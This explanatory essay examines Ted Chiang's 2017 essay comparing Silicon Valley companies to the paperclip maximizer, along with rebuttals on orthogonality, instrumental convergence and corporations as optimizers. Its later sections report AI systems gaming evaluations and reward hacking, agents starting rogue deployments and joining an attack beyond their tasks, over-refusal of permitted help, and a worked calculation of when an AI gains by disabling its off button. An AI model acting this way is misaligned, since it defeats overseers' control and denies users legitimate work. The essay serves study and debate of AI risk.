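# Ted Chiang's "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear" and the paperclip maximizer

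## The essay and the thought experiment it answers

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* is an essay by Ted Chiang, the American science fiction writer whose novella "Story of Your Life" became the film *Arrival*. BuzzFeed News published it on 18 December 2017. The essay discusses a warning that several famous technologists were repeating at the time, that a very capable artificial intelligence given a harmless task might destroy humanity while carrying it out. Chiang argues that a machine that pursues one aim without limit or second thoughts resembles the growth-at-all-costs companies of Silicon Valley, and that the people who fear it have unknowingly modeled it on those companies.

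The story he is answering is fourteen years older than his essay, and by 2017 it had a fair amount of theory behind it.

### The paperclip maximizer

The thought experiment goes back to a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything minds do, including social skill and general wisdom. He excluded corporations, which he considered too loosely integrated to count as intellects. The definition covers only ability and leaves open what such a mind would want, and Bostrom warned against guessing its motives from human psychology.

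Bostrom's paper mentions paperclips twice, first as an example of an arbitrary goal. He wrote that it seems possible for a superintelligence to care only about making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist any attempt to change this. The paper later describes an accident in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The term "paperclip maximizer" comes from these examples and means a very capable AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. The machine isn't hostile to people, but they depend on resources it can use.

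The thought experiment deliberately uses paperclips. As *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains, hardly anyone would give an AI the goal of making them, and the goal carries little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Readers can therefore focus on the structure of the thought experiment.

Bostrom's conclusion in 2003 was less gloomy than the example. He wanted developers to give superintelligence a philanthropic top goal. He thought that building it very carefully, but as soon as possible, would minimize the overall risk to humanity, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons.

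### Two claims that make it more than a joke

Two claims make the paperclip maximizer an argument rather than the joke about a stupid genius it appears to be. Bostrom (2012) gave both their standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Some philosophers hold that certain desires are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this man is irrational, because the man could still be a superb planner. Calling the paperclip machine unreasonable therefore doesn't show that it would be incompetent. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, not what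 will happen, and it allows small exceptions, such as that a very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal. Bostrom does add that a simple goal like paperclips would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the split and dismisses such scenarios as highly unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That seems right about organisms, but it is contestable whether the same holds for minds that engineers build. Even if it does, the argument bears more on how likely a paperclip maximizer is than on whether one could exist.

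Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would have the same intermediate aims. A machine for making paperclips and a machine for curing diseases would both do better with more energy and computing power, and both would fail if somebody switched them off early. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also lists information, self-improvement and keeping options open, and treats most of the aims on its list as forms of power-seeking.

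The idea that an agent has a reason to protect its goal from change is especially relevant to Chiang's essay. Bostrom had already given the reasoning in 2003. Suppose an agent's top goal is X, and turning itself into something that wants Y would make X less likely. A rational agent will not make the change, because it can judge the change only by X. Bostrom allowed that this may not hold for humans, who have competing desires and may have no top goal.

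Researchers disagree about how much follows from convergence. Turner and colleagues formalized part of the idea, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) works through a small case in which an agent can enter the room on its right, enter the one on its left, or shut down. The right-hand room gives it the most power to achieve later goals. Shutdown gives it the least, because the shutdown state leads only back to itself. Across the range of goals the agent might have, the best policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown, but avoiding shutdown does not in itself harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, without proving it, that agents which weigh the distant future almost as heavily as the present would gather resources at other agents' expense. Concluding that such agents would disempower humanity requires the further assumption that they regard doing so as necessary for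 staying switched on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that the argument from convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to support a prediction of catastrophe.

### From paperclips to strawberries

Chiang's example is an AI that picks strawberries, and he never mentions paperclips or Bostrom. He takes the example from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, through a Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd. Chiang dates the article to April 2017, though Fortune (2017) was already recommending it on 27 March as part of the latest issue. In Chiang's retelling, Musk imagined that the AI would redesign itself to pick strawberries better, and might decide that the way to maximize its output is to destroy civilization and plant the whole surface of the Earth with strawberries. Chiang distinguishes this AI, which would cause human extinction as a side effect, from Skynet, the malicious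 computer of the *Terminator* films. He also cites a speech from summer 2017 in which Musk told American governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization."

Musk's strawberry story clearly resembles Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly describes it as Musk's version of Bostrom's AI, and one reader ended a comment with "Also: paperclips" in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), a discussion on the website MetaFilter that began the day Chiang's essay was published.

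Still, replacing paperclips with strawberries changes the story a little. Paperclips suited philosophers because nobody would want a machine to maximize them, whereas a fruit-picking robot is a product that an investor might plausibly fund. Chiang jokes that a superintelligent AI pitching for funding would present the strawberry fields as a long-overdue disruption of land use policy.

According to the standfirst of Chiang's essay, BuzzFeed News had asked a group of writers to consider the forces that shaped people's lives in 2017. The essay first ran as "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI. It's Runaway Capitalism." Most of those words remain in its web address, and Slate Star Codex's reply the following month, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), cites it under that headline. It is less clear when BuzzFeed News switched to the present title. Salon's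 summary of 20 December, *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), has a subheading about Silicon Valley becoming "its own worst nightmare," so the newer wording may have been in circulation within two days of publication. Chiang argues for both the old headline's claim that runaway capitalism is the real danger and the present one's claim about where Silicon Valley's fear comes from.

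### The argument, step by step

He writes as an essayist and does not number his premises. Put in order, they run roughly like this.

1. The AI in the doomsday story has one goal, no insight and no external control. "Insight" is a term that Chiang borrows from psychology, where it describes, for instance, a person with a mental illness who knows that they are ill. He widens it to the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour and ask whether it is a good idea. As for control, he reports that AI forecasters wave away the suggestion of an "off" button as a misunderstanding of the situation.

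2. Technology companies share these traits. They chase market share with "monomaniacal focus," and every start-up would like to grow exponentially until it has a monopoly. Facebook's motto was once "Move fast and break things"; when the company replaced it with a line about stable infrastructure, Chiang remarks, it meant to preserve what it had built itself and nobody else's work. Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Uber presented this as disruption of the auto loan industry, and everyone else, in Chiang's telling, saw predatory lending. Control from outside is weak too, because people in technology have treated it as an axiom since John Perry Barlow's manifesto of 1996 that governments have no jurisdiction over the internet. The managers of a corporation can presumably think about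 what they are doing, but capitalism does not reward them for it, and it presses them to let the market decide what "good" means.

3. Superintelligence is so poorly defined that any form is equally justified. One could as well imagine a benevolent genie that solves all the world's problems, or a mathematician that proves theorems too abstract for any human to follow.

4. The form that people chose therefore reflects the people who chose it. Billionaires like Musk and Bill Gates assume that a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because that was their own attitude in business. Chiang recalls a saying popularized by the critic Fredric Jameson, that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. His twist is that Silicon Valley's end of the world *is* capitalism, in disguise. The technologists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image."

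5. A mind at human level would question its goal. Most adults have at some point stepped back and asked whether their course of action was wise, and Chiang proposes insight of this kind as the best test of whether a machine really thinks at a human level. It is odd, then, to imagine an AI that can solve problems no human can and yet never asks whether the world needs that many strawberries.

6. So the fear does not show a real threat, while corporate power is one. Google, Facebook and Amazon dominate their markets in a way that Chiang calls profoundly anticompetitive, and they escape antitrust scrutiny because they do not raise prices for consumers. The thing to worry about at Google, he writes, is that running an online business without its services is almost impossible, and its AI laboratory DeepMind is no cause for concern.

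Chiang also supports that last judgement with the essay's only piece of technical evidence. AlphaGo Zero had become the world's best Go player within days by playing against itself, but its methods were useless for physical tasks such as cooking scrambled eggs in a stranger's kitchen. This observation about the AI of 2017 could not show that later systems would be harmless, and his argument depends mostly on its other premises.

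Chiang's argument depends more on the claim that superintelligence could take any form than its single sentence in the essay suggests. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander's main complaint in Slate Star Codex was that where a belief comes from does not normally settle whether it is true. But if there were no reason to expect the ruthless machine rather than the genie, the temperament of the people who expect it would be a natural explanation for their belief. AI-risk writers, who argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, can agree with half of this. The idea that a superintelligence might have almost any goal is very nearly the orthogonality thesis. They disagree with Chiang over instrumental convergence, which is supposed to supply the missing reason, and his mathematician is a good test of it. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an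 AI that converts all available matter into computer processors to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory. On that view, the theorem-prover would behave like the strawberry picker despite having a different goal. Chiang does not discuss the point.

### What Chiang does not claim

Chiang concludes that technology companies' fears about AI are probably sincere. He admits it is tempting to think the companies exaggerate a distant danger to distract from what they do with their users' data. But if that were so, he argues, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook should have been issuing the loudest warnings, and Zuckerberg was "actually pretty complacent about AI." Chiang's diagnosis depends on the fears being sincere, because it holds that the people who voice them are describing themselves without realizing it.

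In the essay's last paragraph, Chiang asks companies "not to abandon capitalism completely, just to rethink the way they practice it." Salon's headline was much stronger, naming "predatory capitalism" as the destroyer of human civilization. Chiang hopes that something can bring corporations to their senses, as friends, family or a therapist can for a person, so that they see that a larger market share does not justify everything.

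This remedy is hard to reconcile with Chiang's own diagnosis. If capitalism wears down the capacity for insight in the people who run companies, it is unclear what would prompt them to recover it. A MetaFilter reader in *Corporations are robots, my friend* raised this problem within hours, arguing that competition selects the companies that do best under the existing rules, so ethical ones will not prevail unless regulation or social pressure changes what succeeds. Chiang does say that society looks to government for oversight because corporations lack insight, and he complains that the internet has almost no oversight, but he closes by appealing to the companies.

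## Whether the fear is a projection, and whether a clever machine would stop

Companies may well resemble the machines that technologists fear, but we can't tell from that alone whether the fear is justified. Chiang thinks it isn't, because technologists are unknowingly describing themselves and because a mind clever enough to be dangerous would ask whether the world needs that many strawberries. Critics challenged the first claim within a month. The second got less attention in 2018, but researchers can now partly test it.

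### Stars and fusion plants

In his reply on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander grants the resemblance and explains it by saying that companies and superintelligent machines would both be optimizers, processes that push the world towards high values of some measure. But he is baffled by how Chiang uses the resemblance. People have always borrowed metaphors from science, such as calling the Pentagon budget a black hole, but nobody cites the budget as evidence in a debate about astronomy. Alexander thinks Chiang's case is worse than a stray metaphor, because the two things really do work in similar ways. A fusion power plant would resemble a star for good physical reasons, and it would be backwards to argue that stars are the real fusion plants and that the future will therefore contain no fusion power. If anything, a working example of a mechanism makes another one a little easier to believe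 in.

Chiang never uses the word "projection," which means unconsciously attributing one's own traits to someone else. Alexander does, though Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* (2017) had already used it in a headline the day the essay came out. Alexander, a psychiatrist, is very reluctant to assume that a patient is projecting unless he knows the patient well. He describes amateurs who hear a patient say "I think my husband hates our kids" and suggest that the patient is the one who unconsciously hates them. The clever interpretation makes it easy to dismiss a real concern, and the amateurs are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the children.

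He also thinks that looking for resemblances between a belief and the people who hold it can discredit any belief. In one of his parodies, Einstein imagined super-stars that suck up everything around them because he had helped university science departments suck up resources that should have gone to the humanities. In another, nuclear physicists saw chain reactions in atoms because they had written a letter that led to a project that led to two destroyed cities. In a third, Watson and Crick came up with a molecule made of two intertwined strands because they worked closely together. The theories in these parodies are all correct, which shows that the method produces an equally plausible story whether a belief is true or false.

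One of Alexander's readers distrusted the method of replacing an opponent's argument with a silly one and refuting that instead. The complaint has some merit, because black holes, chain reactions and DNA all have strong direct evidence behind them, and superintelligence in January 2018 did not. Alexander comes close to conceding this with his last comparison, in which a writer dismisses global warming as a projection by Hollywood celebrities, whose industry had its own harassment scandals. He says this sounds more blatant than Chiang's argument only because readers already accept that global warming is real. But that is a considerable difference, because the motives of people who believe a claim matter much less when there is strong direct evidence for it.

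### Where the idea came from

Alexander also objects that the worry did not start in Silicon Valley. He traces it to Bostrom at Oxford and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time. Leading AI scientists publicized it, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did.

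This seriously weakens the claim that Silicon Valley *created* a devil in its own image. It does less damage to a weaker claim that Chiang could make instead. He asks why a scenario that "sounds absurd to most people" persuades so many technologists, and the answer might be that founders who want to grow without limit find Bostrom's machine unusually easy to believe in, whoever thought of it.

But if the weaker claim is right, people who run ruthless companies should fear AI more than other people do. The complacency of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg about AI is some evidence against this, though Chiang takes it as a sign that other people's fears are sincere. Hawking and Chalmers are also evidence against it, since they took the danger seriously and had no start-up whose behavior they could project onto AI. A few examples can't settle a question of psychology, but Chiang himself names only two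 fearful businessmen, Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a belief is false because of how someone came to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé was right that benzene is a ring, even though he said the idea came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail.

The origin of a belief does matter when the only reason to accept it is that somebody else holds it. The governors who listened to Musk in the summer of 2017 were in this position if they did not know the argument behind his warning. If Chiang is right about what shaped Musk's opinion, they should give it less weight and return to whatever they thought before he spoke. They would have no new reason to think that the machines will be safe. Anyone who has read Bostrom can check the reasoning directly and does not need to rely on Musk's opinion.

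### An essay about capitalism

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One commenter at Slate Star Codex read Chiang as arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons that make billionaires think AI is dangerous. On this reading, Chiang isn't arguing that AI is safe, and his argument works only if the billionaires' reasoning is roughly sound. Another commenter found Chiang neutral about AI, or at most complacent, and suggested that everyone worry about both AI and capitalism. A third thought the two subjects belonged together because the companies most likely to build a runaway AI value money above nearly everything else.

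This is a better argument than the one Alexander attacks, but it isn't all of Chiang's. Chiang grants that the fears are probably genuine, then adds, "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat." Taken strictly, this means only that sincere people can be wrong, which nobody disputes. But he then offers an explanation of the fears to replace the threat, which is that technologists cannot conceive of moderation as a virtue. He also writes that recent advances don't make him worry about a superintelligent AI "waking up."

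His later statements suggest the same. Olsen, writing for the University of Notre Dame, describes a New Yorker essay in which Chiang argued against an "intelligence explosion," where programs endlessly design better versions of themselves. Chiang found the idea less plausible the more closely one looked at its assumptions. He told Perrigo, a journalist at TIME, that a computer making itself superintelligent is a really interesting story idea, but that it is "jarring" to hear people discuss it as something that will actually happen. The commenters had drawn a sound argument from the essay, but Chiang does doubt the danger.

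The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives the shortest version of the objection in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018). He admires Chiang, whose story "Understand" he considers probably the best account he has read of what attaining superintelligence might be like. In his summary, Chiang argues that AI and capitalism both relentlessly optimize for something that doesn't quite match human well-being, but only capitalism exists at present, so only capitalism is a real danger. Häggström calls this last step a non sequitur.

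He is right about the argument as he summarizes it, but his summary leaves out insight, the capacity to question one's own behaviour. If a superintelligence would have insight and companies don't, then companies could be dangerous while the machine was not, and the conclusion would follow. Chiang's argument depends on that premise.

### Knowing and caring

The idea that a clever machine would stop is appealing. Someone who asks a machine for strawberries plainly doesn't want civilization to end, and a machine that can outthink humanity could surely work this out. On this view, a machine too stupid to understand the request poses little threat, and one that understands it would stop.

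A third possibility is that the machine understands perfectly well what people want but has no interest in it. Alexander's example in Slate Star Codex is Facebook, which "knows" that people enjoy meaningful offline relationships, because it consists of human beings who know that, but has no incentive to act on it. One of his readers made a similar comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, but people who learn this don't usually feel obliged to have as many children as possible.

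Chiang's "insight" combines three abilities: noticing what one is doing, judging it, and acting on the judgement. The strawberry picker would have to be good at noticing, or it couldn't predict the results of its own plans. But judging also requires a standard. Chiang writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realize that covering the planet in strawberry fields isn't in "its or anyone else's best interests." This is obviously true for everyone else, but whether it is true for the AI depends on the AI's goal. If its only goal is to produce strawberries, covering the planet in them is in its interests. People who step back from an obsession with work can judge it by its effect on their family or health, but, as Bostrom had argued, a machine with a single goal has no other standard to judge by.

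Chiang accepts that a corporation can act without insight even when its employees are capable of it. If that capacity doesn't restrain a corporation, it is hard to see why it must restrain a machine.

Chiang could answer that intelligence and goals are not so separate, and that a system unable to revise its goals fails his test of human-level thought. But the strawberry-picking AI might fail that test and still be able to cover the world in strawberry fields, because the doomsday scenario doesn't require a machine that thinks as people do.

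A more practical answer would be to tell the machine to do what its makers mean. AI-risk writers have long replied that somebody must first get the machine to care about that instruction, while it is still too simple to correct its makers' mistakes. Otherwise, they argue, a superintelligence could explain where its programmers went wrong and see no reason to change. This reply is somewhat weaker than it was in 2017. Language models understood ordinary requests long before they could outperform people at most things, so developers can use that understanding while training them. It is still unclear how far training also makes a model care about what its makers mean.

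### The theorem-prover and the off button

AI-risk writers don't find Chiang's theorem-proving mathematician reassuring because of instrumental convergence: a machine with that goal could prove more theorems by avoiding shutdown and gaining resources. Suppose a machine's goal is to prove as many theorems as it can. It proves 1,000 a year in one data center, and its operators plan to switch it off after two years. If it leaves the off button alone, it proves 2,000 theorems. If it disables the button and runs for twenty years, it proves 20,000, or 200,000 with ten data centers.

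The operators may also catch the machine tampering with the button and shut it down at once. If the probability of this is *q*, tampering in order to run for twenty years in the original data center yields an expected (1 − *q*) × 20,000 theorems, which is more than 2,000 whenever *q* is below 90%. A weak machine that is nearly certain to be caught therefore does best by leaving the button alone, while a stronger machine with the same goal may do best by tampering.

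Chiang sees Silicon Valley's libertarianism in the assumption that an AI would ask only "who is going to stop me." But a machine calculating how best to achieve its goal would behave the same way without that attitude or any fear of death.

The argument does rely on the words "as many as it can." A machine that wants to prove one particular theorem and then stop has much less to gain from a longer life, and one that spends its time on proofs without caring how many it completes has nothing to gain. Chiang's description fits all of these machines. A reader at Slate Star Codex distinguished an AI that just sits in a laboratory and publishes from one determined to secure its place there by any means necessary, and added that even the harmless one wouldn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Another commenter used Chiang's premise against him, arguing that if superintelligence is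 equally likely to take any of a billion forms, only a lack of imagination would make someone assume that most of them are safe to live with.

Whether an AI could get away with tampering is a separate question, on which the sceptics have a good argument. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that an AI must pay for its servers and that nearly everything on Earth already has an owner. It would have to pay people, persuade them, or threaten them, and governments are practised at dealing with armed challengers. Other readers replied that there are ways to influence people besides money and threats.

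METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments," sets of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust, so *q* in the calculation was still high in early 2026. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

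### What existing systems do

We can't test a superintelligence, but weaker systems already show that a machine can understand an instruction and still not respect it. In mid-2025 METR was cataloguing "reward hacking," in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) attributes this behaviour to misalignment because the systems are aware that users don't intend it "and cheat anyway." These were only tests, and nobody was hurt, but Chiang's argument leaves out the possibility that a machine could know what people want and do something else.

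Later models did the same kind of thing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. Nobody prompted the models to break the rules, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules rather than knowingly broken them. In some runs, however, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and it then sometimes went ahead and sometimes held back.

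The AISI results don't fit either side's view well. Cheating should become rarer as models improve if insight comes with intelligence, and more common if ruthlessness does, but AISI found no clear trend. It thinks the details of how developers train a model, including alignment training, have a substantial effect.

The most serious case came in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, and that they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. This is uncomfortably close to the strawberry story, because the goal was trivial and outsiders were harmed.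 But some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which a single-minded maximizer would be unlikely to do. METR also describes an agent that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious, so agents of this kind could evidently reconsider what they were doing, although hundreds carried on.

Some sceptics argue that present models aren't ruthless optimizers. Language models mostly accept correction, and companies have little reason to build an agent that would predictably harm people, so anyone who expects a ruthless one has to explain how it would come about by accident. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) lends this some support. In the study, 18 models shared out resources with a teammate, aiming to find the split worth most to the team. The leading models from Google, OpenAI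 and Anthropic always found it when they worked alone with all the facts. When a teammate pushed, tried to make them feel guilty and threatened to walk out, they reached it in only 14% of conflicts. In 81% they accepted the teammate's weaker offer, whereas a ruthless optimizer would have held out. The cheating results partly answer the sceptics, though, because no developer wanted that behaviour either.

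The same study contains the best recent evidence of models refusing to do harm. In some tasks a teammate repeatedly urged the model to take a shortcut that could hurt someone, and in others the teammate falsified or hid a result and asked the model to go along. The leading models passed at least 93% of each kind of task. They seemed to distinguish between breaking a rule and causing harm. Claude Opus 5.5 three times approved a colleague's decision to switch off a faulty software test, although its instructions forbade changing the tests, but it refused every time when switching off a check could have harmed someone.

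The high scores are evidence against the idea that capable machines must be indifferent to the damage they do. They are weaker evidence for Chiang's view that intelligence brings restraint, because Wu and colleagues attribute them to training, in which safety is a central concern. They are also poor evidence of how a system powerful enough to defy its operators would behave, because in the theorem-prover's calculation, a machine that expects to be caught behaves well whatever its goals.

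In 62% of the leading models' failed runs across all the teamwork tasks, the model noticed the problem but still failed. The models passed 97% of tasks they started themselves, but 81% of the same tasks when they took over from a weaker model that had already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test. They often said the cheat was wrong but left it in the code.

A model's refusal can be just as detached from its judgement. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even when helping posed no independent safety concern. In most cases they engaged with the reasons the rule didn't deserve to be obeyed, but declined anyway. Unlike the cheating models, these erred on the side of caution, but in both cases a model could weigh up what it was doing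 without its conclusion changing what it did.

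## Whether corporations resemble misaligned superintelligences

Chiang sees a similar gap in corporations between knowing and acting. Many AI-risk writers agree that companies are often misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals other than the ones people in general want them to pursue. But they disagree about how much we can learn from companies about a machine far cleverer than any human.

### An older comparison

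The idea predates Chiang's essay. *The UFAI among us*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, described corporations as AIs that use people as components. "UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI," though the author admitted in the comments to choosing the term more for emotional impact than accuracy. One commenter, whom another reader identified as Eliezer (evidently Yudkowsky), found it amusing that people of a certain political bent call corporations superintelligences but never say the same of governments and religions. He complained that they were diverting effort from a neglected danger to a cause that already had millions of supporters.

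The British science fiction writer Charles Stross made the comparison in "Dude, you broke the future!", a talk he gave in Leipzig less than two weeks after Chiang's essay came out. Stross (2017) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and describes Tesla as a battery maximizer and SpaceX as a maximizer of the payload it puts into orbit. He also applies instrumental convergence to companies, arguing that they all need revenue, whatever they make, because without it they go bust or a bigger company takes them over. Boing Boing (2017) grouped him with Chiang as thinking that technology bosses project their fears of their own businesses onto computers, and Stross does call Musk's alarm about AI "mirror-blind."

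Chiang uses companies to explain where the fear of AI comes from, whereas Stross uses their history to predict how AI will behave and how well governments will cope with it. Regulators made cars much safer by requiring seat belts and crumple zones, though about 1.25 million people still die on the roads each year. Regulators can also end up serving the industry they came from, or act too late. Eight years after Uber was founded, Europe's top court ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross expects the law to do even worse against AI that changes faster than companies do.

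Stross's prediction works only if companies and AI are alike in the relevant ways. He himself notes that the paperclip maximizer has one agenda, while companies have several at once, including those of whoever is currently in charge.

### How clever a company can be

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, examined the comparison in 2018. He was mainly answering the argument that societies keep companies more or less under control, so they could control a superintelligence in a similar way.

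Miles accepts that companies are more or less agents, because they make decisions and act to achieve goals. He also considers them generally intelligent, because the people in them are. But according to *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, the AI-risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser thought organizations shouldn't count as intelligences because they are less versatile than humans. Miles seems to have the stronger argument, since a company can hire a specialist for almost any task.

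He is less sure that companies are superintelligent. SpaceX can design a better rocket than any one engineer could, but a calculator is also better than any human at arithmetic without being superintelligent. A rocket team with experts on engines, aerodynamics and electronics has a superhuman breadth of ability, but in each subject it is only about as good as its best expert. If a task can't be split up, the company may do no better than one very good employee. Large groups can even do worse than one person, as when Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the rest of the world, whose players cooperated over the internet.

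AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, makes the same point with an example from physics. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, although a company can easily do things no individual could, such as selling coffee in thousands of places at once.

A company can also ask many people the same question and keep the best answer. Miles built a small model of this. Suppose the quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of *s*. If *n* people each have an idea independently, the expected quality of the best one is

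100 + *s* × *m*(*n*),

where *m*(*n*) is the expected largest value among *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Miles sets *s* at 20, but the averages he reads out fit a value near 10.

| People (*n*) | *m*(*n*) | Expected best idea, *s* = 20 | Expected best idea, *s* = 10 | Miles's spoken figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 | 106 | 107 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 | 125 | about 125 |
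| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 | 132 | about 135 |

The discrepancy doesn't affect his point that extra people help less and less. With *s* at 20, going from one person to a hundred adds 50 points, and adding another nine hundred adds only 15. Miles leaves viewers to work out the result for seven billion people, which is about 228, roughly twice as far above the average as the result for a thousand.

Miles points out that even this model overestimates companies. It assumes that people's ideas are independent, but colleagues often share the same training and blind spots. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is *r*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the gain, so a thousand people would reach 132 instead of 165.

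The model also assumes that somebody recognises the best idea. If managers chose at random, the expected quality of the chosen idea would be 100 no matter how many people they asked. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator thought was a mistake, but the move more or less won the game. Miles thinks a company playing Go would almost certainly have rejected that move even if an employee had suggested it.

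Speed is another limit on companies. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, from latency, the time one piece of work takes. Ten people can add up a thousand numbers faster than one person by dividing the list, but they can't divide a simulation in which every second depends on the one before. Companies have superhuman throughput but react slowly, while software could be superhuman at both. Miles thinks companies' slowness is a big part of why governments can control them.

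All this concerns companies' abilities, and Miles left the question of whether they are misaligned for another video. The limits he describes matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to learn from companies how to control a superintelligence. They matter less to Chiang's complaints about the companies themselves, because the conduct he criticizes, such as Uber's car loans, didn't require superhuman ideas.

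### An argument that proves too much

The comparison can also be used against people who fear AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts takes the usual argument for catastrophe and replaces the AI systems with corporations. In her version, companies pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity would want. A company that pursues only revenue might be useful for a while and then gain enough influence to do blatant harm. Companies are also more capable than individuals, so we should expect them to gradually take control of the future.

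By this reasoning, companies would be about as dangerous as superintelligent AI. Grace agrees that the argument identifies real problems with companies, but says people don't generally expect those problems to kill everyone. She concludes that the argument must be wrong or incomplete, because it leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone accepts.

Grace anticipates the replies that companies consist of people who can restrain them, that they aren't clever enough, and that they don't pursue their goals coherently enough. She answers that anyone making the argument about AI must then mention these limits and explain why they won't protect us from machines. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

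Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, try to fill this gap by arguing that companies have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A company employs a small share of the world's people, and its employees only partly agree on what they want and lose a lot of effort to poor coordination. They expect AI developers, by contrast, to keep building more capable systems until some of them could overpower everyone. That difference is real, but it makes the argument depend on a forecast that AI will keep improving and that people's ability to control it will not keep up.

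Governments may also be a better comparison than companies, because they are more powerful than any company and several have built nuclear arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity. Companies might look less harmless if governments let them own such weapons.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital, a website about making AI safe, gives a longer list of differences. A paperclip maximizer could improve its own algorithms, think much faster than people and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. A company that needs more brainpower has to hire more people, who then have to talk to each other. Its rivals, its trading partners and the governments it deals with are also made up of people about as clever as its own staff.

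Employees also restrain a corporation. Even people at a tobacco company might object to a plan that, like the paperclip maximizer's, would kill them. Executives who had a rival's boss murdered would run the greatest legal risk themselves, while much of the benefit would go to the company. This is a problem for Chiang's comparison. Fear of prison isn't the insight he has in mind, but it still keeps a company from doing whatever would be most profitable.

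Some of Arbital's other differences are less convincing as evidence about real AI. One is that a paperclip maximizer wants to kill everyone who opposes it, which is true because philosophers imagined it that way. The entry also says that calling corporations "the real danger" derails the discussion unless one has first argued that superintelligence is harmless or improbable. Chiang did offer such an argument, his appeal to insight, but it was weak.

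### External control since 2017

Chiang's comparison of companies with doomsday machines also rests on their "lack of external controls." His remark that Google, Facebook and Amazon escape antitrust scrutiny by not raising prices is out of date. The US government sued Google in October 2020 over its search engine and in January 2023 over its advertising technology. Judges ruled in August 2024 and April 2025 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in both markets.

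Google's free search engine hadn't protected it. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) describes how the company paid Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others to install its search products exclusively. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Google also used its control of an important advertising exchange to force publishers to use its software for selling ad space.

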